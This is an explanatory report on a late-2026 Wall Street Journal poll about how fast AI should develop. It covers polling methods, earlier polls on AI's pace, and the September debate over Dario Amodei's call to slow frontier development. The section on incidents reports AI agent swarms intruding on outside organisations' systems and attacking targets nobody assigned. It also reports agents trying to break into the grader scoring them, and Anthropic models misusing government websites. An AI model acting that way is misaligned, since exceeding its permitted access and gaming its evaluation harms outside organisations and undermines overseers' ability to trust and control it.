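# The Wall Street Journal poll of October 2026 on how fast AI should move

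## What the poll found, and how such a poll is made

In October 2026 the Wall Street Journal published a national poll in which 28 percent of respondents wanted AI to move "full speed ahead". Those who reported the poll described the rest as wanting AI slowed, stopped temporarily or stopped permanently. The Journal had asked a pace question, meaning one about how fast AI is developing or should develop, and "full speed ahead" was one of the fixed answer options.

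The 28 percent is an estimate. Pollsters interview one or two thousand people and infer from their answers what a whole electorate thinks. The mathematics behind that inference is short and works well, but it depends on assumptions about who ends up in the sample, and no real poll fully meets them.

### The Journal's polls and the people in them

In past years a Republican and a Democratic polling firm worked together on the Journal's national polls. Such a pairing helps keep the questions fair, because each firm has clients on its own side and will object to a question that favours the other. Fox News has a similar arrangement. Beacon Research, a Democratic firm, and Shaw & Company Research, a Republican one, jointly directed an April survey for the network, and Braun Research did the interviewing (Fox News, 2026).

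It is unconfirmed whether the Journal kept to its arrangement in 2026, and with which firms. Political Wire's *Trump’s Approval Sinks to 37%* (2026), a short notice of the Journal's September poll, gives the population and the margin of error but doesn't name the pollster. It is also unclear whether the Journal's pollsters reached people that year by telephone, by text message or online.

The Journal probably polled registered voters in October, as it reportedly did in January and September, though two earlier polls aren't enough to be sure. The January poll covered 1,500 registered voters between January 8 and 13, according to MEAWW's *New poll shows Americans trust Republicans more than Democrats* (2026), an article on a minor news site. Political Wire lists registered voters for the September poll as well, with a margin of error of 2.5 points.

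A poll of registered voters leaves out roughly a fifth of adults, and registered voters are older on average than adults as a whole. In a national poll in July 2026, 82 percent of adults said they were registered to vote at their present address (Marquette Law School, 2026). That share has ranged from 76 to 84 percent in Marquette's polls since 2021.

Polling registered voters instead of all adults probably makes little difference to a question about AI. Suppose the full-speed option drew 28 percent of registered voters and 38 percent of unregistered adults. With 82 percent of adults registered, the figure for all adults would be 0.82 × 28 + 0.18 × 38, or 29.8 percent. A ten-point gap between the two groups therefore moves the total by less than two points. If a poll of all adults, such as the one reported the same October in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), differs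 from the Journal's by much more than that, the difference in population is unlikely to be the main reason.

News reports on polls often blur the difference between registered voters and Americans in general. Mediaite's *Americans Trust Republicans Over Democrats On Most Major Issues in Congress* presented the Journal's January findings as what "Americans" believe, though they came from registered voters.

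### Drawing the sample

Polling theory starts from the probability sample, in which the pollster picks people at random from a list that covers the population, so that everyone on it has a known chance of selection. For registered voters, that list is the voter file, which companies compile from public registration records. Fox News's pollsters drew their April sample of 1,001 from a national voter file, choosing telephone numbers so that each region appeared in proportion to its number of voters. Of those sampled, 635 talked to an interviewer on a cellphone, 116 talked to one on a landline, and 250 filled in the survey online after following a link in a text message.

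An online poll can also use a probability sample, if the company recruits its panel at random instead of letting people sign themselves up. Ipsos (2026) used such a panel, KnowledgePanel, to interview 2,545 adults for the Washington Post and ABC News between October 9 and 13.

A volunteer panel consists of people who have signed up to take surveys, usually for small rewards. Nobody knows how likely any given citizen was to join, so the pollster has to adjust the sample afterwards with a statistical model. Cluverius and Castro-Cornejo (2026), in *Survey of U.S. Likely Voters*, describe how the online polling company YouGov does this. It interviewed 1,045 people in early October and matched them by gender, age, race and education to a target sample built from a large government survey and a survey of 2024 voters. It kept the 1,000 best matches for the poll. The method works to the extent that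 volunteers think like non-volunteers of the same gender, age, race and education. That assumption may be close enough for many political questions, but it is less safe for questions about technology, since people who answer online surveys for rewards could well be more at ease with software than other people.

Pollsters mix these methods within a single poll. Marist Poll's *Methodology* (2026), for a survey of 1,289 registered voters on October 19 and 20, lists 282 interviews by telephone, 740 by text and 267 online. Marist drew the telephone sample at random from a commercial voter database. It drew the online sample at random from several commercial panels, after a contractor had matched the panel members to the same database. It also gave two attention checks to people who filled in the survey on the web, and excluded anyone who failed either.

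### Weighting, toplines and breakdowns

However the pollster draws the sample, some groups answer more readily than others. Weighting corrects for this by counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population. Suppose people under 45 make up 40 percent of the population but only 20 percent of those who answered. The pollster then counts each younger respondent as two people (40 divided by 20) and each older one as three quarters of a person (60 divided by 80). If half of the younger group and 30 percent of the older group choose some answer, that answer gets 34 percent before weighting and 38 percent after.

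Real polls do this for several characteristics at once. Marist weights by age, gender, income, race and education, and adjusts the regions for turnout in similar elections. Targets are harder to set for registered voters than for all adults, because the census counts residents, not registered voters. Marist takes most of its targets from the voter database and the one for education from a government survey.

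The results then come out in two forms. One is the topline, which gives each question's exact wording and overall results, usually with the fieldwork dates (the days of interviewing) and the sample size. Readers need it to check a newspaper's summary of a poll, because a headline seldom reproduces the question. A topline may still be incomplete. Marist, for example, warns that it may hold some questions back for later release.

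A breakdown is the set of results for one group of respondents, such as a party or an age group. Some pollsters publish many of them. HarrisX (2026), in a tracking poll for Forbes, included columns for party, 2024 vote, age, income, ideology, parenthood and "business decision makers". Marist is more cautious and leaves out groups with too few interviews.

### The margin of error

Had the pollster happened to draw a different thousand people, the result would have come out slightly differently. The margin of error is the range within which this element of chance would usually move a result. For a simple random sample it is

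1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. A single yes-or-no reply has a variance of p(1−p). Averaging n independent replies divides that variance by n, and the square root turns it into a typical error, called the standard error. The 1.96 comes from the bell curve, 95 percent of which lies within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. The "95 percent" describes the procedure: Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) puts it as one poll in twenty falling outside its own range.

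For p = 0.28 and n = 1,000 respondents, p(1−p)/n is 0.2016/1,000, and its square root is 0.0142. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives a margin of 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points, so the range runs from about 25 to 31 percent. For a subgroup of 300, the margin is 5.1 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many interviews, because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of n. Pollsters generally publish the margin for p = 0.5, where it is largest. For 1,000 people that is 3.1 points, slightly more than the chance error in a result of 28 percent.

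Weighting, by contrast, increases the margin of error. When a few respondents count double, the total depends more heavily on which individuals happened to answer, as it would in a smaller sample. The design effect measures this loss of precision. It is commonly approximated as the average of the squared weights divided by the square of the average weight. In the example with the two age groups, the average weight is 1, so the design effect is 0.2 × 2² + 0.8 × 0.75², or 1.25. The margin is multiplied by the square root of the design effect, so a realistic design effect of 1.5 would raise a margin of 2.8 points to 3.4.

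Some pollsters leave this out of the published margin. The table compares some stated margins with those the plain formula gives for p = 0.5. Marist published its design effect, and the other values in the last column come from comparing the two margins.

| Poll | Respondents | Plain formula | Stated margin | Design effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ipsos, October 2026 | 2,545 | 1.9 | 2 | close to 1 |
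| Marist Poll, October 2026 | 1,289 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 1.82 |
| Cluverius and Castro-Cornejo, October 2026 | 1,000 | 3.1 | 3.84 | about 1.5 |
| Emerson College Polling, July 2026 | 1,100 | 3.0 | 2.9 | none visible |

Ipsos does include weighting in its margin, which is still low, evidently because the weights on that sample varied little. Weights can vary more on other panels recruited at random. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the topline of a survey on one such panel, reports a design effect of 1.68 for its 1,330 adults. Emerson calls its figure a "credibility interval" and describes it as similar to a margin of error. The figure is about what the plain formula gives for 1,100 people, so it seems not to account for weighting.

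The Journal's margin, like Emerson's, appears to make no allowance for weighting. The plain formula gives 2.5 points for 1,500 respondents, which matches the margin Political Wire listed for September. If the September sample was the same size as January's, a design effect of 1.5 would raise the margin to 3.1. This is an inference, because a sample of about 2,300 with that design effect would also produce 2.5. For a result of 28 percent among 1,500 people, the margin would be 2.3 points without weighting and 2.8 with it. With either margin, chance in drawing the sample could not plausibly account for the gap between 28 percent and a majority.

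Results for subgroups are much less reliable. A May 2026 poll by AP-NORC (2026), a research centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's survey organisation, had a margin of error of 3.8 points for all 1,117 adults. The margin was 5.9 points for its 412 Republicans, 5.8 for its 486 Democrats, and 8.7 for the 219 people in neither group. The difference between two groups is even less certain, because both results can be off. Its margin is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins, which for Republicans and Democrats is √(5.9² + 5.8²), or 8.3 points. A seven-point gap between the parties in such a poll could easily be chance. The same rule applies to differences between two separate polls. If each has a margin of 2.8 points, a difference smaller than about 4 points is weak evidence that opinion has changed.

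### Errors outside the formula

The formula covers only chance, and Ipsos notes that polls also differ for other reasons. Most people whom a pollster contacts never answer. Suppose one person in twenty takes part, and 28 percent of those who answer want full speed, compared with 32 percent of those who don't answer. The true figure is then 31.8 percent, and the poll is off by almost four points. A hundred thousand interviews would not fix this, because they would all be with the kind of people who answer. Weighting removes the error only where the difference between the two groups is explained by traits the pollster can measure, such as age or education. If people who distrust technology also ignore text messages from strangers, weighting by age will correct part of the error at best.

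Weighting can also introduce errors. Many pollsters ask respondents how they voted in 2024 and weight the answers to match the actual result. In *Total Recall Bias*, a study for the election-research group State Navigate, Nuttycombe, Foley and Kersting argue that this went wrong in 2026 because many former Trump voters no longer admitted having voted for him. Suppose a sample contains 500 Trump voters, of whom 50 now deny it. The pollster sees 450, concludes that the sample has too few Trump voters, and counts each of them 1.11 times. Those still loyal to Trump then also represent the disillusioned. The study estimates that the practice shifts the results of a standard question about the congressional vote by around two points, or one on a more cautious reckoning, unless large numbers of Republicans were also refusing to take part. Such an error would affect a question about the pace of AI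 only to the extent that loyal Trump voters answer it differently from everyone else, and the effect would probably be smaller.

The way a poll is conducted can also affect its results. When the Washington Post and ABC News moved from telephone interviews to online questionnaires, Ipsos cautioned that differences from earlier results might reflect the change of method. Respondents could tell a telephone interviewer without being prompted that they had no opinion, while online they can skip the question or, if the questionnaire offers it, select "no opinion". Ipsos also randomizes the order of some phrases so that no answer benefits from always coming first.

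Fox News warns in the notes to a poll on regulating AI that the wording and order of questions can influence results. This applies directly to the 28 percent in the Journal's poll. The reported answers include one favoring speed and three favoring different degrees of restraint, and the margin of error doesn't show which of them a person content with the present pace would have picked.

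## What Americans told pollsters about the pace of AI before September 2026

The Journal's question, as others reported it, offered no answer for people content with the present pace of AI. Four poll questions about pace from the first half of 2026 did offer that answer, and between 19 and 33 percent of respondents chose it. Between 59 and 71 percent said AI was moving too fast, and no more than 6 percent said it was moving too slowly.

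Americans already favored slower AI development over faster in 2023. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites two results from that year. In the AIMS survey, which tracks attitudes to AI, 49 percent thought development was too fast, 30 percent thought the pace was fine, 2.5 percent thought it was too slow, and 19 percent were uncertain. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank, found that 72 percent preferred slowing AI down and 8 percent preferred speeding it up. In a more detailed version of its question, 72 percent still preferred slowing down, but 15 percent preferred speeding up.

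### How AI should develop

Two polls in late 2025 asked what should happen to AI. The first came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had a stake in the answer because it campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. It released the results in October with an open letter urging companies to stop pursuing superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities (Nolan, 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI*).

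The polling firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 adults online between September 29 and October 5, reaching them by text message and through a panel. Its slides, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), give a margin of error of 2.2 points, which comes from the standard formula for a simple random sample and doesn't account for weighting.

Respondents read descriptions of "expert-level AI", autonomous systems that match skilled human experts at work such as research, medicine and corporate strategy, and "superhuman AI", which would significantly exceed the best humans at nearly every mental task. Both descriptions mentioned a controversy between proponents, who promise benefits, and critics, who warn of risks. Respondents then rated lists of benefits and risks as reasons for or against development. Most had probably thought harder about the dangers than people do in an ordinary poll,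 and had considered far more powerful systems than the chatbots they knew.

Nearly three quarters of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. Respondents rated each approach separately and could support more than one, and some seem to have supported almost all of them. Among people who did badly on the survey's quiz about current AI, heavy regulation was the most popular approach and an immediate pause came second, but 39 percent supported unrestricted development.

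On another question, about 57 percent said expert-level AI should never be developed, or should be developed only once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. Another 17 percent favored leaving it to normal business processes or developing it as quickly as possible. For superhuman AI, the figures were 64 and 16 percent. The slides are inconsistent, since their summary puts the 17 percent at just under one in ten. The Future of Life Institute's own announcement, *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025), leads with a lower figure of 5 percent in support of fast, unregulated development, which may be the share who chose the quickest option alone.

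Fox News offered voters a plainer choice in its poll of December 12 to 15, 2025, which covered 1,001 registered voters and had a margin of error of 3 points. Balara (2025) reports in *Voters say go slow on AI development* that about 8 in 10 favored a careful approach, to manage potential risks to the United States. The other 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement, to stay ahead of countries like China. Like the Journal's poll, it had no option for people content with the present pace. Each option also included a reason, so a voter who wanted rapid progress for the sake of medicine had to accept a reason about China or choose caution.

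A majority of every group that Balara mentions favored caution. Support for it was highest among women, Democrats, liberals and voters under 30, while men, Republicans, conservatives and voters over 65 were more willing to forge ahead.

Other polls also found some support for arguments based on international rivalry. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 60 percent considered competing with other countries a good reason to develop expert-level AI, though this ranked sixth among seven possible benefits. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, 51 percent of voters wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on regulation and 49 percent wanted it to act independently.

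AI ranked eighth among the ten concerns in the December topline (Fox News, 2025), with 63 percent of voters extremely or very concerned about it. The figure was 90 percent for inflation and high prices and 86 percent for the price of healthcare. Climate change and illegal immigration ranked below AI.

### Too fast, about right or too slow

In 2026 pollsters mostly asked whether AI was moving at the right speed. Between January 23 and 26, Fox News (2026) asked whether the use of AI in the United States was moving too quickly, at the right pace or too slowly. In February, Pew Research Center (2026) asked "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing..." and offered the answers "too quickly", "too slowly", "at about the right pace" and "not sure". It varied the order of the first two between respondents.

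The highest figure came from YouGov's weekly poll for the Economist. In early May, YouGov (2026) asked "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?" and offered three answers, none of which let people say they were unsure. Three weeks later, YouGov (2026) asked a new sample "Do you think AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" and included "don't know" as an answer.

| Poll | Fieldwork, 2026 | Respondents (margin) | Too fast | About right | Too slow | No opinion | Too fast, among those with an opinion |
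| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fox News | January 23–26 | 1,005 registered voters (3) | 59 | 33 | 6 | about 2 | 60 |
| Pew Research Center | February 17–23 | 5,119 adults (1.6) | 63 | 19 | 2 | 16 | 75 |
| YouGov | May 9–11 | 1,549 adult citizens (3.5) | 71 | 27 | 2 | not offered | 71 |
| YouGov | May 29–June 1 | 1,604 adult citizens (3.5) | 65 | 22 | 1 | 12 | 74 |

The last column assumes that people without an opinion would have split like everyone else, which may be wrong. Still, it suggests that opinion did not soften in May, despite the drop from 71 to 65 percent. The share content with the pace also fell, and the 12 percent who now chose "don't know" account for both declines.

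YouGov's 71 percent figure measures how Americans felt about the pace of AI, not whether they wanted it slowed down. People who called the pace too fast would presumably prefer it slower, but some of them may oppose any government action to reduce it.

News reports on the January poll overstated its findings in a similar way. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gives the exact Fox figures, concludes that voters overwhelmingly think AI is moving too fast for the government to regulate it properly. Fox News had asked about speed and regulation separately. It found that 59 percent thought AI was moving too quickly and 63 percent lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate it. Many people presumably gave both answers, but nobody asked them whether AI's speed was the reason the government couldn't regulate it properly.

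In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March telephone poll of 1,397 adults with a margin of error of 3.3 points, 51 percent said AI development was moving faster than they had expected, 38 percent said about as fast, and 8 percent said slower. This question measured surprise, and an enthusiast can be pleasantly surprised, so the 51 percent doesn't belong in the same series as the results in the table.

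The parties differed little by American standards. In early May, 77 percent of Democrats, 69 percent of independents and 68 percent of Republicans told YouGov that AI was moving too fast. In the second poll, the figures were 71, 59 and 66 percent.

The differences by age are harder to explain. In early May, people over 65 were the most likely to call the pace too fast, at 79 percent, compared with 64 percent of adults under 30. Fox News found the same pattern in January. Yet when Fox News had asked six weeks earlier about careful or rapid development, voters under 30 leaned more towards caution. That question's mention of China may have moved older voters towards speed. It is also possible that younger people are more used to rapid change in technology but still want somebody to manage it. Polls disagree on whether younger people are more optimistic than older people about AI's effects. In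 Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 48 percent of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years, compared with 37 percent of those 50 and older. But in early May YouGov found 33 percent of adults under 30 optimistic about AI's long-term effects, the highest share of any age group, although pessimists clearly outnumbered optimists among them too.

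### Liking AI and wanting it slower

The best evidence that Americans were not generally hostile to AI comes from a HarrisX poll of 2,011 registered voters in July 2026. In that poll, 56 percent had a favorable view of AI and 36 percent an unfavorable one, according to the New York Post article *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026). Of those interviewed, 72 percent agreed that AI could help people spend less time on repetitive tasks, and 71 percent believed it was the start of a new industrial revolution.

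Other polls found less favorable views of AI. In April, Fox News found that 64 percent of independents and 61 percent of Democrats viewed AI unfavorably. In December 2025, RMG Research asked 1,000 registered voters whether AI programs like ChatGPT were good or bad for America. Forty-one percent said good and 40 percent said bad (Napolitan News Service, 2025). Without the wording of the HarrisX question, it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the question and how much from the respondents. The 56 percent result still deserves weight because it comes from a large sample, and it makes it difficult to argue that most voters reject AI outright.

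It also fits the results on pace better than it might seem to. If a percent of a group hold one view and b percent hold another, at least a + b − 100 percent must hold both. So if the HarrisX result and the Fox result from January both describe registered voters correctly, and opinion didn't change between them, at least 56 + 59 − 100, or 15 percent, of voters like AI and think it is moving too fast. The true overlap is probably a good deal larger, because it would be 15 percent only if every voter who doesn't like AI thought it was moving too fast.

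The same reasoning is safer within a single poll. In YouGov's survey of late May and early June, 65 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly. YouGov also showed respondents statements about AI without naming their sources, and 65 percent agreed with one, adapted from Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, that AI will open up ways of doing things that we cannot even imagine today. At least 30 percent of the sample therefore held both views.

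Fear of extinction explains little of this wish for a slower pace. Only 22 percent agreed with a statement, adapted from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence. Since 65 percent thought AI was moving too fast, at least 43 percent thought so without agreeing with that statement.

Many people judge AI's effect on themselves differently from its effect on the country. In the same poll, 37 percent expected AI to affect them personally for the better and 35 percent for the worse, while 17 percent expected it to affect the economy for the better and 41 percent for the worse. YouGov notes that, on many topics, Americans tend to be more positive about their own lives than about other people's. An accountant who saves an hour a day with a chatbot can like the tool and still worry that employers will stop hiring junior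 accountants before anyone has worked out what they should do instead.

People may also want AI's benefits but want checks first. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 83 percent considered curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI. Nearly three quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, so more than half must have held both views. Regulating AI like pharmaceuticals was also among the three most popular approaches, and few people who support drug testing oppose medicine.

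Most frequent users of AI also thought the government had done too little to regulate it. In the summer wave of a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 63 percent of heavy users, meaning those who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, held this view, eight points fewer than among people who had not used it at all. Heavy users were less pessimistic about AI's impact on the country, which 29 percent of them expected to be negative, compared with 54 percent of non-users. *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026) describes a January poll by Ipsos in which 63 percent of adults said AI products made them nervous and the same share expected to use AI tools more in the future. At least a quarter of adults were therefore both nervous about AI and planning to use it more.

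### What moved over the year and what stayed level

Pew Research Center (2026) has the longest series on the general mood. Since 2021, it has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share more concerned was 37 percent in November 2021 and 38 percent in December 2022. It jumped to 52 percent by August 2023, in the first months after ChatGPT's release, and has been between 50 and 52 percent in every survey since. In the June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, which had a margin of error of 1.8 points, 52 percent were more concerned, 37 percent were equally concerned and excited, and 9 percent were more excited, half the share in 2021.

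Other pollsters recorded a clear decline in favorable views of AI over the past year. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a report on research with Bentley University, the share who believed AI does more harm than good rose from 31 percent in 2025 to 39 percent in 2026. Opinion shifted even faster in RMG's polling on ChatGPT and similar programs, where the lead for "good for America" fell from 20 points in July 2025 to one point in December.

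Both declines look less dramatic next to the 2023 results, when Gallup's figure was 40 percent and RMG's lead was also one point. Among adults as a whole, opinion on these two measures improved by 2025 and then fell back to its 2023 level. Pew's series shows no such improvement, perhaps because people can be concerned about AI and still believe it does some good.

Young adults became much more negative about AI than they had been in 2023. Gallup found that 47 percent of those aged 18 to 29 thought AI does more harm than good, up from 36 percent in 2025 and 30 percent in 2023. Over the past year, the share of them with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30 to 20 percent, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29 to 41 percent. Annenberg's results don't show young adults becoming more negative still between spring and summer 2026. The share of adults under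 30 who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 53 to 47 percent, but each wave included just over 200 of them, so the six-point change could easily be chance.

Annenberg's survey is the best guide to short-term change because mostly the same people answered it twice, between February 17 and March 20 and again between June 16 and July 19. Of roughly 1,300 respondents in each wave, 1,241 took part in both. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42 to 39 percent, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65 to 68 percent. Neither change was statistically significant.

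Opposition to new data centers in the respondent's own area, however, rose from 49 to 61 percent. The 95 percent range for that change is about 7 to 17 points, and the increase was nearly the same among the people interviewed twice. General views of AI held steady while many people made up their minds about new data centers nearby.

Expectations about jobs also worsened in surveys by three pollsters. The share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64 percent in August 2024 to 71 percent in June 2026 in Pew's surveys, and from 73 to 79 percent in a year in Gallup's. Quinnipiac University found the largest increase, from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026. Over the same period, the share of Quinnipiac's respondents who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 percent. The share who thought it would do more good fell by only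 four points, so most of the increase corresponds to a drop in the share without an opinion.

Meanwhile, more people were using AI, but familiarity did not make them noticeably more comfortable with it. Pew Research Center found that 49 percent of adults used chatbots in February 2026. In 2024, when Pew worded the question slightly differently, 33 percent said they had ever used one. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37 to 51 percent in under a year.

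Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively rose from 62 percent in 2024 to 67 percent in February 2026. Over that period, the share fell from 70 to 61 percent among Republicans and rose from 54 to 74 percent among Democrats, presumably because the presidency had changed hands.

It is harder to tell whether opinion on the pace itself changed, because none of these pollsters asked the same question about pace twice. Excluding people without an opinion, 60 percent of respondents to the AIMS survey in 2023 thought AI was developing too fast, and the equivalent figures in 2026 range from 60 to 75 percent. The lowest and highest of the 2026 figures, from Fox News and Pew, came within a month of each other, so most of the spread must come from differences between the polls, which could hide a rise of a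 few points since 2023. When CBS News polled Americans about AI in September, its results had no exact baseline.

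## Calls for a slowdown and the government's answer, September and early October 2026

CBS News interviewed its respondents from September 16 to 18. A few days earlier, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and President Trump had rejected the idea. Over the next three weeks, Trump signed a voluntary accord with AI companies and announced a task force.

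### The incidents

Much of the September debate stemmed from what AI agents had done in the preceding months. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using software on its own. Agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all intruded on the systems of outside organizations, as Hendrix notes in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (2026), a review of the polling for the news site Tech Policy Press.

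The most serious case involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI released an official report on the breach in late August, and METR, which evaluates advanced models, also investigated it. According to Amodei, a swarm of agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to break into the "grader" that was scoring its performance. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

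Meta said that one of its models had breached another company's systems. Anthropic had incidents that Amodei describes as similar but less severe. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had misused government websites. The Washington Post reported this on October 9, so poll respondents interviewed before then would not have known about it.

The companies released much of this information, so voters' impressions of how often agents misbehave depended partly on how much the companies chose to disclose. This was one of the problems Amodei's proposal was meant to address.

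### What Amodei asked for

Amodei had long argued for a middle course between refusing to build advanced AI and building it too fast. He thought that if responsible companies refused, people would lose its benefits or authoritarian governments would get it first, but that rushing would be reckless. He still believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but two things persuaded him that the middle course now required a slower pace.

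One of Amodei's concerns was that AI had been improving drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. This is called recursive self-improvement, and he fears it could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results. His other concern was the Hugging Face breach. He thinks a swarm with the same bad tendencies and greater abilities could cause a catastrophe. He worries that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

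The alarm is based mostly on that forecast, because the breach itself did little harm. The breach shows that agents can pursue a goal in ways nobody wanted, but how soon such behavior becomes catastrophic depends on how fast their abilities grow. A reader who doubts the recent acceleration therefore has less reason to be alarmed.

Amodei also explained why he hadn't supported a pause in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for one. He said nobody could have used the time well. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception or cheating, so studying them for those dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in instructive ways, and Amodei believes that spending an extra year or two on making models safe before they reach critical levels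 of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

He did not ask for a halt. "Pacing", as he defines it, leaves companies free to go on training models and making technical progress, provided they take adequate time to make each one safe and outside evaluators confirm that they have. Progress, he writes, "will still seem fast". His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading AI company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of continuing access that an employee has. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the way it trains models as well as the finished products. Banking regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately and called on governments to require it of other companies.
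2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of this coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify that everybody complied.

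The step that Anthropic took alone makes it possible to check promises about speed, but it does not slow anything down by itself. The promises would come with the other two steps, which no single company can take.

News reports simplified the proposal. In the Associated Press report *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) write that company leaders wanted a slowdown so that government regulation could catch up. Amodei's main reason for a slowdown is that the technical work of making models safe has to keep up, though he also wants governments involved and says that society needs time to deliberate. A voter who distrusts regulators might accept the technical reason and reject the regulatory one.

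### Support and suspicion

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, both responded favorably. So the heads of three competing AI developers now supported some restraint.

Others thought the companies had not gone nearly far enough. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Coxon and Amodei agreed that the danger was serious but disagreed about whether Anthropic could be trusted to handle it. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, reported the resignation in its September newsletter and described a surge of public attention to AI risk. It also quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. His personal estimate of the risk of extinction within a decade was more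 than 10 percent, though he judged current models to be low-risk.

Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, also raised the issue of trust. He agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, and that regulation can change what companies find profitable. He objects to letting the industry police itself, and especially to giving Amodei the leading role. Anthropic was winning the race at the time. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, had made a profit in two consecutive quarters, and was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion.

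A limit on everyone's speed tends to favor whoever is ahead, because it gives the others less chance to overtake. Amodei says one advantage of coordinated pacing is that companies would not have to sacrifice their commercial position. Karpf's criticism fits some parts of the plan better than others. Outside evaluators with a legal right of access would be a real constraint on Anthropic, but an agreement among companies on how fast to go is much closer to self-regulation, unless a government sets the terms.

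### Trump's reply

Trump had rejected a slowdown by September 14, two days after the Washington Post reported Amodei's call. The president told reporters that "we're leading China in AI" and that "whoever wins AI, wins." As Hendrix quotes the exchange, Trump conceded that "we can put guardrails" but complained that "negative forces" were raising the subject when they shouldn't be.

The argument assumes that the country with the best AI gains a decisive advantage and that the United States would lose its lead by slowing down. Amodei accepts much of this and also wants to keep advanced AI out of the hands of authoritarian powers, but he says that coordinated pacing could preserve the American lead. The disagreement is mainly about whether slowing down would forfeit that lead, which depends on what China would do.

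A one-year delay for American companies would shrink their lead over Chinese companies by a year, and eliminate a lead of less than a year, unless Chinese companies were delayed by a year as well. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would therefore put the American lead at risk unless other countries slowed down too or the United States were far ahead. His third step would remove this risk, but he concedes that compliance would be hard to verify.

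Trump's argument also has a gap, because he treats losing to China as the main danger, while the danger Amodei describes could come from an American company's own agents. Being ahead of China would not protect against that and might bring it on sooner. Amodei doubts that guardrails could solve the problem without slowing development, since he thinks safety work is falling behind.

The dispute soon became an issue in the November midterm campaign. According to Hendrix, The Washington Post wrote that Democrats had "seized on" the administration's resistance to regulation as a line of attack. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that the president's approach amounted to letting companies "do whatever they want".

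On September 29, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. An executive order of the same day directed federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence" but left the legal definition unchanged, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The Future of Life Institute had used the word for AI that surpasses human abilities, but after September 29 a poll respondent who heard it might reasonably have thought of an ordinary chatbot.

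Reuters reported in December that the White House had since set deadlines under the accord for internal safety teams, outside auditors and minimum standards for internal controls. The outside auditors somewhat resemble Amodei's embedded evaluators. None of these measures limits how fast a company may develop its models, so they fit Trump's preference for guardrails over a slowdown.

The Washington Examiner reported that Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on October 4, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Choosing an intelligence chief fits the administration's view of AI as a contest with China, though worries about misuse and security could also explain the choice.

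### The CBS News poll

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) appeared on September 18, the last day of fieldwork. Its headline said Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for the network, with a margin of error of 2.5 points.

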